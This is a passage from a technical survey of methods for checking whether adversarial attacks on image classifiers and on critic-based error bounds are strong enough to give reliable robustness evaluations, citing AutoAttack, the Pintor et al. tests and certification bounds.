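If the attack still fails after this check, the next step is to plot three quantities along its path: the smooth objective, the hard metric with the current critic, and the hard metric with a critic re-solved every few rounds.

| What the curves show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The smooth objective never changes | Gradients are zero, perhaps from rounding or a low temperature |
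| The smooth objective jumps up and down | The steps are too large, or several critics are nearly tied |
| The smooth objective is still improving at the end | The attack stopped too early |
| The smooth objective improves but the hard metric does not | The smooth loss is a poor substitute for the count |
| The hard metric improves only until the critic is re-solved | The attack fits one particular critic |

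Pintor and colleagues turned several of these patterns into automatic tests for classifiers. One test checks whether an attack stopped too early by tracking the lowest loss so far and measuring the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 overall, and 0.05 of that fall comes in the last ten steps, the share is 3.3%, which is above their limit of 1%, so the attack should run for longer. Another test draws 100 points very close to the input and reports a problem if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. For a re-solved critic, the tester can look for the same instability by retraining the critic on unchanged data with different random seeds.

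They tried the tests on seven defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong. The table gives accuracy under attack on 100 images. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its step size automatically, and its column shows the result from the better of two losses.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | AutoPGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
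| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Very noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
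| Deep neural rejection | Attack had not converged | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The tests found a fault in all seven evaluations and none in two sound ones used as controls. Pintor and colleagues picked defences with known faults, so the table shows that the tests can detect such faults, but not how common the faults are. The researchers also warn that an attack that passes every test may still be weaker than some other attack.

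Attacks often stop too early because they run for a fixed number of steps. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports running two attacks from a popular package past their default limits and finding that many images needed more steps, with the number varying from image to image. It recommends a solver that stops when the gradient is nearly zero and the perturbation is within its budget. For these metrics, the attacker has to apply this rule to the smooth objective, because the gradient of the hard count is zero almost everywhere.

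### Changing the attack

The true worst case does not depend on the attacker's settings, so if the result changes a lot with the temperature, the number of unrolled training steps or the choice of smooth loss, at least some of the attacks were too weak. If a higher temperature strengthens the attack, the gradients had probably vanished. If more unrolled steps strengthen it, the attack had missed part of the critic's response. If a different smooth loss strengthens it, the original loss was flat or misleading.

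*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how much such a change can matter. On a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had almost all rounded to zero, dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger. Across 43 models, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the difference-of-logits ratio, and never more than 5 points lower.

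Changing an attack's starting point can matter just as much. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that try to change as few pixel values as possible. With no limit on the number of changes, one older attack fooled a well-known robust model on only 14.7% of images. The same attack succeeded on every image when it started from images that the model already misclassified. Pintor and colleagues had also found that attacks with no size limit failed on some images for this model and five others, but they tried only ten images per model.

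The tester should also try a search that uses no gradients. If it does better than the gradient attack, the gradients are misleading. A worse result tells the tester little, because random search in many dimensions is weak. If the critic is re-solved, it must be retrained for each trial, so the search has to be small. For 68 images, the tester could keep the original and attacked versions of each and look for the best mixture by swapping a few at a time. The tester needs to compute the model's logits only once for each version, and a linear critic on ten logits trains quickly.

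### Exact answers on small problems

On a small enough problem, the tester can compute the true worst case and check whether the attack finds it. For example, if there are two source points and six target points on a line, and each target point can move to any of ten positions, there are a million possible target sets. A threshold critic can divide eight points in at most nine ways, so nine million evaluations give the exact answer. If the attack falls short of it, the cause is a wrong sign, a poor smooth loss or a search that gets stuck. Passing this test is little evidence that the attack works on images, where the search space is far larger.

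For a linear critic on a larger data set, the tester can use mixed-integer optimisation on the held-out data. Even if the solver runs out of time, it gives the best critic found so far and a proven ceiling on the discrepancy of any critic in the class. In the example with a true error of 40%, the bound needs a discrepancy of at least 0.316 to hold. If the solver finds a critic that reaches this value, the class was rich enough. If the ceiling is below it, the solver has proved that no critic in the class could have made the bound hold, which none of the other checks can do.

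### A proven bound beside the attack

Even a strong attack gives only a lower bound on a model's worst-case error rate, since a stronger one may exist. Certification methods give an upper bound by proving, for individual inputs, that no permitted perturbation can change the model's label. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes how they do this for classifiers, by maximising a tractable upper bound on the margin. If an attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and a certificate covers 55 others, the worst-case error rate is between 30% and 45%.

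A certificate for a frozen critic is useful even if the evaluator will re-solve it. Re-solving can only raise the discrepancy above that of a fixed critic $f_0$, so the worst possible violation is at most

$$\max_{T'}\big[\mathrm{err}_{T'}(h) - \mathrm{dis}_{T'}(h,f_0)\big] - \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{dis}_S(h,f_0) - c .$$

Because $f_0$ is fixed, the tester can bound the maximum one image at a time, without solving a nested problem. Suppose certificates show that an attacker could make $f_0$ agree with the model on a wrong answer for at most 30% of images, and that on another 10% the model will stay right and $f_0$ will keep disagreeing. The maximum is then at most $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$. If source error is 5%, source disagreement is 2% and the sampling term is 0.034, the true error can exceed the error bound by at most $0.20 + 0.02 - 0.05 - 0.034 = 0.136$, or 13.6 percentage points. If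 an attack against a fully re-solved critic produced an excess of 5 points, the worst-case excess is between 5 and 13.6 points.

The upper figure is valid only if the evaluator's critic is at least as good as $f_0$, and a poorly trained critic could be worse. Evaluators can avoid this problem by including $f_0$, perhaps trained on an earlier, trusted batch of data, among the critics from which they choose the best. The lower figure is valid only if no better critic exists, and confirming that requires the ceiling from a mixed-integer solver. Marchant and colleagues report violations but no proven limits of either kind.

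### Current practice

Most researchers now test classifiers with AutoAttack, an ensemble that Croce and Hein introduced to avoid hand-tuned settings. It runs four attacks: AutoPGD on cross-entropy, AutoPGD on a difference-of-logits loss for nine wrong classes, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of them. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower.

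*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack on 1,024 images to follow the 2019 guidelines, because AutoAttack combines different attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) searches automatically for the best combination of attacks.

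Evaluations can still go wrong. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two kinds of network trained on voting data, and traced them to the limits of floating-point numbers. On a third kind, AutoPGD did not consistently succeed more often as the budget grew, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. A modified difference-of-logits loss overcame the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent work, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established training method, masks gradients under some settings, and that flawed gradients and single random trials had exaggerated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that measured robustness is particularly sensitive to how researchers configure the attack.

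Comparisons between attacks have also become stricter. *AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the best known solution. It found bugs that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. A fair comparison of attacks on a re-solved critic would have to count critic training runs too, because they can take most of the computation.

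Tools such as AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to a metric that retrains its critic for each data set. AutoAttack attacks each image separately and keeps whichever of its four attacks worked on that image. But the critic is trained on all the images together, so combining the most successful images from different attacks may produce a critic that none of those attacks faced. The tester therefore has to compare whole data sets and retrain the critic for each one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attacks on classifiers always need tailoring to the particular defence, which is harder to automate when the critic changes with the data.
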